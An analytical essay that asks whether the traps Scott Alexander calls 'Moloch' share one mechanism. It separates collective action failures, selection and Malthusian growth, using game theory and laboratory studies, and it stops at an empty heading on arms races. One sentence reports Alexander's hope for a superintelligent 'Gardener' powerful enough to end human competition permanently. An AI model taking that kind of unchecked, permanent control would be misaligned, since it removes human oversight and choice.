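# Selection, collective action failure and Malthusian dynamics: are the traps called "Moloch" one mechanism?

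## What the Moloch essay says and what is in question

"Moloch" is an informal name for situations in which competing parties all end up worse off than they could be, and none of them can get out alone. The usage comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a long essay on the blog Slate Star Codex by an American psychiatrist writing under the pen name Scott Alexander. His more technical term for them is "multipolar trap". People now use both terms for arms races, academic publishing, social media and the competition between AI companies.

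In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Allen Ginsberg borrowed the name in his poem *Howl* (1956) for a monster made of armies, banks and skyscrapers. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it. He illustrates the question with an exchange from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want to do. He says that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop." The essay is about why they can't. Alexander does not believe in a demon. He portrays the system as a person mainly to show how little it resembles one, since nobody in it controls it.

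The essay's first example is an imaginary country, based on a passing remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a dystopia with no dictator. The country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. If all citizens expect the others to comply, each takes the shocks and would help kill a neighbour who refused, because refusing to help is also punishable by death.

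Someone who controlled everyone's behaviour would end the shocks immediately. Alexander calls this standpoint the "god's-eye view" and contrasts it with the view from within the system, where each person controls only their own conduct. He repeats the contrast for nearly every example that follows. It works as his test for a trap, in which a better arrangement is obvious from the god's-eye view but nobody within the system can bring it about alone.

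### The fourteen examples

Alexander introduces his cases as real-world ones, though a few of them (the prisoners, the rats) are plainly models.

1. The prisoner's dilemma: two players each gain by betraying the other, and both do worse than if they had kept faith.
2. The dollar auction: odd bidding rules lead people to pay ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, by steps that each look reasonable.
3. Fish farms on a lake: each owner saves money by switching off a filter, and the waste ruins the water for all of them.
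4. The Malthusian trap: rats on a rich island multiply until food runs short, and rats that give up art for foraging take over.
5. Capitalism: a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more cannot, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him.
6. The two-income trap: families take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses as before.
7. Agriculture: farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers, even if hunting and gathering was the better life.
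8. Arms races: countries pay for missiles that lie unused in silos, since a country without them risks invasion.
9. Cancer: a cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows its neighbours, and eventually the body dies.
10. The race to the bottom: governments cut taxes and regulations to attract business, or lose it to governments that do.
11. Education: students chase prestigious colleges because employers hire by college, whether or not anybody learns much there.
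12. Science: better statistical methods would help the whole field, but a scientist or journal that adopts them alone reports fewer exciting discoveries.
13. Corporate welfare: officials who would cut subsidies to companies risk losing office to officials who would keep them.
14. Congress: representatives please their own districts at the country's expense. In Alexander's figures 9% of Americans liked Congress, while 62% of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person.

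He divides the list by how intense the competition is. In examples 1 to 10 it is intense, and anyone who will not sacrifice everything else to compete dies out. In examples 11 to 14 some outside force, usually social stigma, keeps the competition weak. Those systems still work fairly well, but they waste resources year after year and nobody in them can fix the problem.

### The principle and the restraints

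Alexander writes that a single principle unites all of these cases. Parties compete for some good, X, and a chance comes up to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X". Those that take it do well, and the rest die out. Once all the remaining parties have taken it, their positions relative to one another are about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. This repeats until there is nothing left to trade away.

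Some of the examples fit this very well. In the two-income trap, X is the ability to buy a house, the sacrificed value is time at home with the children, and the families end up in the same order as they began. Others fit only loosely. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, nobody dies out. The country of electric shocks, which Alexander uses to introduce the subject, does not fit at all, because its citizens are not competing for anything. Shared rules and the threat of punishment keep the shocks going, and he later recommends the same two ingredients, agreements and enforcement, as the way out of traps.

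If the principle operated unchecked, everyone would already be living on the edge of starvation. Alexander offers four reasons why they are not:

- Excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they need not fight over it. He thinks humanity is living through such a period now.
- Physical limits. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each one.
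- Competition that serves people's values, which he calls "utility maximization". A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept.
- Coordination. Governments, guilds, schools and circles of friends can all make rules and punish people who break them.

Coordination is the only one of these that he counts as a good reason. He regards the others as fragile. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises its yield but sickens its customers without their knowing, competition stops protecting them. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, competition stops protecting the workers too. Later in the essay, he expects technology to erode the physical limits and the surplus, and to weaken the tie between profit and what people want. Technology could make coordination easier or harder. He thinks a society that withdrew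 from the competition would lose to the societies that kept competing. His one hope is a "Gardener", a machine far more intelligent than people that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition permanently.

### Basic terms

The fish farms come from an earlier piece of Alexander's, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), which he had first put online about five years before the repost. The numbers in it are simple enough to show what several terms mean. A thousand companies each run one farm on a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm lowers the earnings of every farm by $1, so with a thousand farms polluting nobody earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *n* farms are running without filters, then

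- a farm with a filter earns 700 − *n* dollars;
- a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *n* dollars.

These sums are *payoffs*, numbers that represent how good an outcome is for one party. Here the numbers are amounts of money, but often only their order matters. In the simplest game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs show which of two outcomes a player prefers, but not by how much.

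A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299 whether or not the other farmers filter. So they all switch off. Once 400 have done it, each of those 400 makes $600, less than the $700 he made when everyone filtered, but switching back on alone would cost him another $299. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is an outcome in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. The lake's only equilibrium has every filter off and every farm earning zero.

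An *outcome better for everyone* is one that each party prefers to the outcome they have. All filters on, with each party earning $700, is better for everyone than all filters off, but it is not an equilibrium. The comparison requires the same parties in both outcomes. An island with two thousand well-fed rats is not better for everyone in this sense than the same island with ten thousand hungry ones, because eight thousand of those rats would not exist.

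An *externality* is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it. The farmer who gains $299 costs the other 999 farmers a dollar each, and he pays none of that $999. Alexander's other example is a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer. Both are happy with the deal, but the wasps sting the neighbours.

The farmers might sign a pact to filter. But if one farmer, whom Alexander calls Mike, stays out, he makes $999 a month while each signer makes $699, and the signers start to leave the pact. In Alexander's story, the way out is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't filter.

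Explaining the rats requires different terms, because a rat population can change even if no rat makes a different choice. *Fitness* is, roughly, the number of surviving offspring that an organism of a given type can expect to leave. A *heritable trait* is one in which offspring tend to resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of wolves whose long legs let them make narrow captures, so that genes for long legs get copied. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the usual short definitions share a core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness, which does not include rationality. Players in evolutionary games also need only have strategies, perhaps hardwired ones, that pass to their progeny, according to SIUE's teaching notes, *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*.

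Genes are not necessary either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, "evolution" can also mean change in beliefs and norms over time. Alexander's rats belong to sects, and if young rats grow up in their parents' sect, love of art is heritable even without genes for it.

*Subsistence* is the level of food or income per person at which births balance deaths. The population grows above that level and shrinks below it. Subsistence need not mean destitution or famine, though on Alexander's island it comes close.

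### One mechanism or several

The fourteen bad results have three possible causes. In a *collective action failure*, or strategic trap, each party chooses sensibly given what the others do, but together their choices leave all of them worse off than they could be. Under *selection*, the carriers of some traits survive or get copied more than the carriers of others, so a trait can vanish without anyone deciding to give it up. In *Malthusian dynamics*, a population grows until it has no surplus resources left.

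Alexander's statement of his principle contains elements of collective action failure, selection and Malthusian dynamics. "The opportunity arises" is the language of choice, "die out" is the language of selection, and he calls the end point of intense competition subsistence, which is Malthus's subject. His rat example also involves more than one process. The rats first breed up to the ten thousand that the island can feed, and art plays no part in this. Then a sect drops art to spend more time scrounging, slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. The sect's founders may have chosen to give up art, but it could then disappear from the island without any other rat making that choice.

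The question is whether the fourteen examples share a mechanism or only a bad result. The god's-eye view shows that a better arrangement exists and that nobody can reach it alone. This is true of the lake, the island and the country of electric shocks, but it doesn't explain how each situation arose, so it cannot settle the question. Readers also disagree about what "Moloch" refers to. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* treats it largely as a claim about selfishness, which a small amount of altruism would undo, while Alexander's own *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) uses the word for total competition.

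The answer matters in practice because a measure that cures one kind of trap can be useless in another. On the lake, a fine of more than $299 a month would make filtering the better choice for every farmer, and the filters could go back on the same day. An extra $500 a month for each farm would leave the filters off, but it would still help the owners, who would keep the money because the number of farms is fixed. Extra food would not help the rats for long. If the island could feed twice as many, it would soon hold twenty thousand rats, each as hungry as before. Art can last on the island only if something changes which rats survive. Persuading this generation that art is worthwhile would do little good, because the persuaded rats would spend less time foraging, die a little more often and leave fewer young.

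Two cases of selection can need different treatment, as a pair of examples from Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex shows. Foxes that breed fast leave more descendants than foxes that breed at a sustainable rate, so foxes overbreed, eat most of the rabbits and starve. Cells that divide fast outgrow cells that do their jobs, and the result is cancer. But the cells of a body start out with a common genome, and bodies compete with other bodies, so evolution has built defences against cancer into that genome: immune cells that attack tumours, and programs that make a cell destroy itself when it begins to turn cancerous. A fox population has no common set of rules for evolution to improve in this way, and in Alexander's simple model the foxes go on overbreeding.

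## Questions that tell the mechanisms apart

Game theorists, biologists and economists each have tests for the traps in their own field, but someone with a case labelled "Moloch" usually doesn't know which field it belongs to. The five questions below combine those tests into a tool for sorting cases. Most of the questions come from these fields, but the set as a whole does not.

1. Does someone choose, and would different beliefs about the others change the choice?
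2. What is the order of the payoffs?
3. Does the reward depend on rank?
4. Would the outcome still arise if nobody ever changed behaviour, and only survival or copying differed?
5. Would it still arise if all the parties were identical and their numbers grew whenever there was a surplus?

Questions 1 to 3 distinguish the traps that come from people's choices. Questions 4 and 5 test whether the bad result would remain without choice. Many cases get a yes on more than one question.

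### What each question isolates

A farmer on the lake gains by switching off his filter whatever the other farmers do, so his beliefs about them don't affect his choice. A fine would change his mind. In the country of electric shocks, a citizen who became sure that her neighbours would no longer enforce the rules would stop the shocks immediately. She needs only a believable sign that the others have stopped too. A cancer cell has no beliefs or options, so strategy can't explain cancer.

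The question about beliefs is easy to get wrong when an action needs many people to succeed. In *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, Alexander imagines a company, Wanda's Widgets, with a million customers who each pay it $100 a year. It earns an extra $10 million a year by doing something horrible that offends all of them. A rival sells equally good widgets for $150. About 100,000 customers would have to leave before the company lost more than it gained, so a customer's decision seems to depend on how many others she expects to join her. But if she expects only a few, she wastes $50 by switching, and if she expects far more than enough, the boycott will work without her. Her choice matters only if her leaving is what makes the company's behavior unprofitable. She therefore does better to keep buying under almost any belief she might hold, which makes the boycott much more like the lake than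 like the country of electric shocks.

The order of the payoffs determines which strategic trap the parties are in. Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. For one farmer facing the other 999, T is $999, R is $700, P is zero and S is a loss of $299. That order, T > R > P > S, defines a prisoner's dilemma. If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, the game is a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game. In the version in *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), each party does best when everyone cooperates and worst when it alone cooperates, so there is a rational case both for cooperating and against it. In chicken, where T > R > S > P, each party wants the other to yield. A party that expects cooperation will cooperate in a stag hunt but defect in chicken.

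To find out whether rank matters, we can ask what would happen if every party halved its effort at the same time. If everyone's rewards would stay the same, the competition is positional, meaning that equal efforts cancel out. For example, if every family bidding for a house near a good school halved its overtime, the same families would get the same houses. Fish farms that pollute a shared lake are not in positional competition, because all the farmers would get richer if every farm halved its waste.

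Rank can also decide who survives, so choice and selection need separate questions. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive by doing better than their actual competitors, even if none of them tries hard or knows why it did better. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road. If the petrol moves to another road, so does the traffic, although no traveller has changed course. Similarly, employers might all truthfully say that they did not adjust their workforces when wages rose. Firms that happened to use less labour would still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm would end up using less labour.

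Biologists can write the same distinction as an equation. In the form of the Price equation in *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013), the change in the average of a trait is

Σ (Δ*q*ᵢ) *z*ᵢ + Σ *q*′ᵢ (Δ*z*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is the trait of party *i*, *q*ᵢ is the share of the population made up of that party and its copies, and *q*′ᵢ is that share afterwards. The first sum is selection: the shares change while the traits stay constant. The second is change within the parties themselves.

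Suppose five garment makers pay $10 an hour and five of the same size pay $8, so the average is $9, and a year later it is $8.40. Perhaps three of the $10 firms went bankrupt and three copies of the $8 firms replaced them. The first sum is then −0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 8, or −$0.60, and the second is zero. Or perhaps all ten firms are still in business and three of them cut their wages from $10 to $8. Then the first sum is zero and the second is 0.3 × −2, which is also −$0.60. Because the average falls by the same amount either way, you need records that follow each firm to tell which happened. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies the equation to the rules of online communities. It uses the term "stochastic forces" for everything other than selection, even though that would include deliberate changes of policy.

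Selection needs differences between the parties, so making them all identical removes it. Their behaviour also has to stay fixed, because identical parties can still trap each other, as the identical fish farms do. If a shortage still comes back whenever numbers grow, growth is enough to explain it. A Malthusian shortage should also go away if numbers are held constant.

Mixed cases are common. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1994) distinguished equilibrium processes, in which each part adjusts to its surroundings, from filtering processes, which eliminate whatever doesn't fit. He added that mixed cases can arise when some parties' adjustments become the filter that others face. This happens to Alexander's garment maker. His rivals choose their prices, and those prices determine whether a firm that refuses to cut wages stays in business.

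### The fourteen examples

The verdicts below apply to the examples as Alexander tells them.

| Example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prisoner's dilemma | Strategic trap: prisoner's dilemma | Betrayal pays whatever the other player does, and nobody dies or multiplies. |
| 2. Dollar auction | Strategic trap: war of attrition | The runner-up has to pay too, so each bidder keeps going in the hope that the other will quit. |
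| 3. Fish farms | Strategic trap: prisoner's dilemma with many players | Switching off a filter gains $299 however many others filter, and the number of farms never changes. |
| 4. Malthusian trap | Malthusian growth, selection and a depleted commons | Growing numbers bring hunger, hunger kills more of the artists, and the rats use up food they share. |
| 5. Capitalism | Selection, with a strategic trap | A firm that never cut wages would go bankrupt, and owners who see this coming cut them. |
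| 6. Two-income trap | Strategic trap: positional competition | If every family gave up its second job, each would get the same house as before. |
| 7. Agriculture | Selection, with Malthusian growth | Foragers who never changed their ways lost out to farming peoples, whose numbers grew with their food supply. |
| 8. Arms races | Strategic trap: positional competition | Safety depends on relative strength. The payoffs are a prisoner's dilemma if a country would arm against an unarmed neighbour, and a stag hunt if it would rather not. |
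| 9. Cancer | Selection | Cells choose nothing, and the lines that divide fastest take over. |
| 10. Race to the bottom | Strategic trap, with some selection | Governments cut their own taxes to keep business, though Alexander adds that those who refuse lose power. |
| 11. Education | Strategic trap: positional competition | Employers rank applicants by college, so a prestigious degree is worth less if everyone has one. |
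| 12. Science | Strategic trap: stag hunt | Alexander thinks scientists would adopt better methods if everybody else did. |
| 13. Corporate welfare | Strategic trap and selection | Some officials back subsidies in order to stay in office, and officials who won't back them lose it. |
| 14. Congress | Strategic trap: prisoner's dilemma, with some selection | Favouring one's own district pays whatever other members do, and voters remove members who don't. |

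Selection plays some part in half of the examples. Malthusian growth plays a part only in the rat and agriculture examples, although Alexander describes the end point of all ten intense competitions as the Malthusian trap.

Some of these verdicts would change with the facts. If a journal could gain by printing only striking results after all the others had reformed, journals are in a prisoner's dilemma even if scientists are not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* replies to nearly every example, and two of the replies are relevant to the table. The first is that scientists are already cooperating to challenge poor statistical methods, which is easier to explain if they are in a stag hunt. The second is that the United States has long complained that its allies in Europe and Japan spend too little on defence. An ally that saves money because someone else will defend it is in a different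 trap from a rival that spends too much, so the verdict on arms races applies only to rivals.

### The rat island, one ingredient at a time

Alexander's rats have a dozen children each and fill their island within a couple of generations. The sect that makes no art then displaces the others. Meanwhile, the rats eat the island's nuts faster than the trees replace them. Sects that ration their nuts lose out to sects that don't, the nuts run out, most of the rats die, and the cycle begins again.

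Suppose first that the population doesn't grow. Every pair of rats leaves exactly two surviving young, and there are never more than a hundred rats. Food is so plentiful that rats who spend afternoons on art die no more often than the others, and a hundred rats can't exhaust the nuts. Stopping growth therefore solves all three problems, but only if the limit applies to every sect. Alexander points out that a sect which limited itself to two offspring per couple would disappear among its more numerous enemies. A voluntary limit would bring back selection, this time in favour of large families.

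If the population can grow again but there is no selection, each young rat takes up art or ignores it at random, whatever its parents did. Artists still die a little more often, but the survivors' habits don't pass to their offspring, so the next generation has as many young artists as the last. The island fills up with ten thousand hungry rats, some of whom still make art. The nuts still run out, because ten thousand rats eat more than the trees can grow, even if no sect is greedier than another.

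Removing the commons changes less. If the trees dropped the same amount of food every year, however much the rats had eaten the year before, the population would stop crashing and settle at ten thousand. The rats would be as hungry as before, and art would still disappear.

A commons can be depleted through a strategic trap or through selection. Rats that think ahead can see that any nuts they save will feed other rats, so they eat them, for the same reason that a fish farmer switches off his filter. Rats that don't think ahead at all can also deplete the nuts, because families that eat more raise more young than families that save. Alexander's version is mostly selection, since the sects that try to ration die out. A ration that every rat had to obey would prevent the crash in both cases, but telling the rats about the shortage would not prevent it in either.

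### Wilberg's reading of the essay

Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, thinks Alexander's general statements are a better guide to his meaning than his list. One of the two statements is that competitors sacrifice some value to get more of X. The other, from the passage on the race to the bottom, is that when one party gains an edge by sacrificing a common value, its competitors must do the same or be "outcompeted and replaced by the less scrupulous".

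Wilberg compares both statements with a prisoner's dilemma played once. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating, but defectors don't become stronger competitors and cooperators don't die out. The game ends in an outcome that both players like less than another they could have had, but things don't keep getting worse until there is nothing left to lose.

According to Wilberg, Alexander describes a population changing over time. Wilberg takes the rats, capitalism and cancer as the core examples and proposes modelling them as an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. In this model, individuals who always cooperate or always defect meet at random, and their payoffs determine how fast each type multiplies. The cooperators' share falls towards zero unless there are no defectors at the start. Wilberg finds more support late in the essay, where Alexander returns to the rats and cancer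 cells to explain why competition would never leave even a small reserve for other values. But Wilberg doesn't claim that his model fits all fourteen examples very well, and he doubts that any single model would.

He is right that a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't produce what the two statements describe. But the cooperators in his own model are fixed, so they can't sacrifice the value itself and survive, as competitors can in Alexander's race to the bottom. The model also tracks only the shares of cooperators and defectors, not how many there are, so it can explain why the rats stop making art but not why there are ten thousand of them.

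### Common misreadings

People often call a case selection when the same parties merely changed policy. Comparing the list of parties before and after reveals this. If the same governments are in power and their tax rates are lower, they changed policy. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, describes a more exact check for firms, a method by Melitz and Polanec. It divides the change in an industry's productivity among firms that survived, entered and left, and splits the survivors' part into changes inside firms and shifts of market share between them. If the method were used on wages, only the changes inside surviving firms would count as changes of policy, while shifts in market share, entry and exit could all be selection.

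A good fit also doesn't prove choice, because selection can produce one too. In Alchian's example, plants grow on the sunny side of a building because leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster. Likewise, a firm whose habits suit its market perfectly may never have adjusted them.

Long survival doesn't prove that a firm's habits helped it, either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. A business that has lasted a century may likewise have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many businesses started out. A trait is selected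 for only if firms with it survive more often than firms without it.

Low incomes can make a strategic trap look Malthusian. The sign that it isn't Malthusian is that extra money doesn't lead to more competitors, as on the lake, where the number of farms is fixed.

McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found more than 3,000 law review publications that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, while equally simple games got almost no attention. He thinks the game appeals to legal scholars because, when played once, it has a single equilibrium and so gives a clear prediction, and because a legal penalty can make everyone better off. A stag hunt has more than one equilibrium, so the payoffs alone don't determine what people will do, and history and culture can influence the outcome. In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, people would cooperate if they could count on the others,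 even with no penalty for defecting. If that is true of scientists, setting a date for switching to better methods might be enough, provided that everyone believed the others would keep to it.

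## Two-party traps: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken need only two players with two choices each. The players choose at the same time, so neither knows what the other will do. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's follow the same pattern.

| Game | Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
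| | Defect | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate (hunt stag) | 4 | 0 |
| | Defect (hunt hare) | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | Cooperate (yield) | 3 | 2 |
| | Defect (stand firm) | 4 | 1 |

In each column of a game, the larger of the two numbers marks the best reply to the other player's move. Two moves that are best replies to each other form an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 2 when both could have had 3.

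Chicken has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma except that the 1 and the 2 have changed places, so the best reply to a player who defects, or stands firm, is to yield. In two of its equilibria, one player yields and gets 2 while the other stands firm and gets 4. Each player would rather be the one who stands firm, but if both do, they get 1 each. In a third equilibrium, each player yields with probability 1/2. They then average 2.5 each, and a quarter of the time both stand firm, which is the worst outcome for both.

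The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, and the payoffs here are those of the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*. A deer is worth more than a hare, but nobody can catch one alone, and any hunter can leave his post to chase a hare. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so he should hunt stag only if *p* is above 3/4. In general, this trust threshold is

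(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

In a third equilibrium, both players hunt stag with probability 3/4, and neither can gain by changing. It is unstable because slightly more trust in the other player leads a player to always hunt stag, and slightly less to always hunt hare. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects only 2 from hunting stag and hunts hare instead.

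Trust is harder to establish in larger groups. Skyrms cites David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs four people, and each of the other three is 90% likely to turn up, all three will be there only 73% of the time, which is already below the threshold.

### Playing more than once

Suppose that after each round of a prisoner's dilemma there is a probability *w* that the same players will play another. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players earn R in every round, for an expected total of

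R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R / (1 − *w*).

Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat earns T once and P from then on, for a total of T + *w*P / (1 − *w*). The first total is larger if

*w* > (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, *w* must be above 1/2. A player could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, but this yields a lower payoff than steady cooperation if *w* > (T − R) / (R − S), which is also 1/2 here.

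Skyrms works out the case where *w* is 0.6. His cooperators never cooperate again after one betrayal, so they are stricter than tit-for-tat, but the totals are the same against these two opponents.

| Own strategy | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 2/3. If *w* rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 1/9. A longer future makes cooperation less risky, but however long it is, two players who expect each other to defect each do best to defect.

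There are many other equilibria. According to the *folk theorem*, if players care enough about the future, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any average payoffs they could jointly achieve, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold him down to. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 2. Alice could cooperate in only two rounds out of three, demand that Bob cooperate in every round, and threaten to defect forever if he stops. She would average 3⅓ and he would average 2⅓. Alice is exploiting Bob, but he has no reason to defect, because his average would then fall to 2.

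### Are most prisoner's dilemmas something else?

The example of Alice and Bob is adapted from Abram Demski's essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. Demski says that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas, including most of Alexander's, are stag hunts, because most of them are repeated. Where they aren't, reputation, an enforceable contract or good knowledge of how the other party thinks can have the same effect. Repetition or any of these substitutes can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium alongside mutual defection.

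He then argues that most real stag hunts have several stags. In his example, two friends want to meet at a pub. Alice gets 20 if they both go to the Xavier and 10 if they both go to the Yggdrasil. Bob's payoffs are the reverse, and if they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both friends. But if each insists on their favourite, they fail to meet. Something similar can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob each demand that the other always cooperate while cooperating only two rounds out of three themselves, and each punishes the other for refusing, they will defect forever. On this view, the main difficulty in most collective action problems is agreeing on terms. Once people have agreed, social norms or governments can usually enforce the deal.

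A reviewer of Demski's essay tested its argument on five examples of the prisoner's dilemma from a Wikipedia page: climate negotiations, personal relationships, advertising, doping in sport and the nuclear arms race. The reviewer thought it fitted all but advertising, where the law generally forbids rival companies to make such agreements. Doping counted as a success only because sports bodies bargain over the testing rules. The athlete's own choice was still a prisoner's dilemma with outside enforcement, so a stricter count would be three out of five. Five examples from one page also can't show how common each game is.

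A second reviewer raised an older objection. If both players know which round is the last, nothing deters them from defecting in it. Because they can foresee that defection whatever they do earlier, nothing deters them in the round before either, and so on back to the first. Every human relationship ends, so perhaps each one is a long prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation can survive if nobody knows which round will be the last. The calculation with *w* already assumes this, since every round could be the final one.

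The blog Nintil, in its reply to Alexander, goes further than Demski and argues that one-shot dilemmas are rare in social life, and that in repeated games the equilibrium, especially for smart people, is to cooperate. The claim about rarity is plausible, though neither Nintil nor Demski counts cases. The claim about the equilibrium is too strong. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if the parties expect to meet again often enough and each can find out what the other did. Even then, it is one of many equilibria, including mutual defection.

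The country of electric shocks, which Demski himself cites, is a good case for testing both views. Suppose a life without shocks is worth 4 to a citizen, a life with them is worth 3, and being killed is worth −100. If she thinks the others will stop enforcing the rules with probability *p*, refusing the shocks is worth 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which beats 3 only if *p* is above about 99%. So this is a stag hunt with an extremely high trust threshold. It isn't a bargaining problem, because all the citizens want the same alternative. The folk theorem also explains how something so bad can last, since eight hours of shocks a day is still better for each citizen than being killed for refusing.

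Nintil's solution is for someone to tell her family over dinner that the system is absurd. Relatives won't kill each other, so they agree, and the idea spreads from household to household until the rules collapse. This remedy suits a stag hunt because it changes what people expect of each other without changing the payoffs. But a family that stopped its shocks the next morning would die if the neighbours had not yet heard. So everyone has to keep up the pretence until almost everybody is persuaded and knows that the others are too.

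### What people do in the laboratory

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw with a known probability decided after each round whether the pair would play another. When a game ended, the subjects started a new one, usually with a different partner, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game, depending on whether the probability of continuing was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, which is the same condition on *w* as above.

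| Game | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 51% |
| 7th | 14% | 49% |
| 15th | 17% | 53% |

With practice, people mostly learned to defect where the theory predicts defection. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, only about half of them tried it, even after fourteen earlier games. This behavior is hard to reconcile with Nintil's confidence about repeated games and looks much more like a stag hunt.

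The trust threshold explains much of the variation. In two of the treatments, the probability of another round was 0.875 and cooperation was an equilibrium. But because the payoffs differed, cooperating was worthwhile in the first treatment if the partner was at least 5% likely to cooperate, and in the second only if the partner was at least 35% likely to. By the seventh game, 86% of subjects cooperated in the first treatment and about a third in the second. Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though their new partner was usually someone else.

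Most subjects seemed to use one of three strategies: always defecting, tit-for-tat, or cooperating until the other player defected and then always defecting. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally, so most of the cooperation in these experiments was backed by the threat of defection.

Knowing when a game will end also matters, as the last-round objection predicts. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length. According to the survey, people cooperated significantly more in the random ones, even when the expected length was the same. But Lugovskyy and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found no such increase in contributions to a public good.

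Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight experiments on stag hunts, with 970 subjects who could not talk beforehand and who changed partners between rounds. In games with the same proportions as Skyrms's hunt, which has a threshold of 3/4, 60% of subjects chose stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth. By the eighth round, everyone hunted stag in some sessions and nobody did in others, so groups with identical payoffs had ended up in different equilibria. In the two games where stag needed only a one-in-three chance of a partner, nearly everyone chose it.

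A high threshold doesn't alone determine how often people choose stag. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, had 192 subjects each play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. The threshold was 80% in all three, but the loss from a wrong guess about the partner, relative to the gain from hunting stag together, was ten times as large in one game as in another. By the eighth round, 31% of subjects chose stag in the game with the larger losses and 55% in the other. A follow-up experiment in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* suggests that the difference came from the risk of choosing stag. When the range of stag's payoffs relative to hare's stayed constant, a bigger reward for guessing right didn't change how often people chose stag.

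Success can also carry over from one game to the next. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had subjects play a series of similar stag hunts, and when a convention emerged, it was to play stag.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

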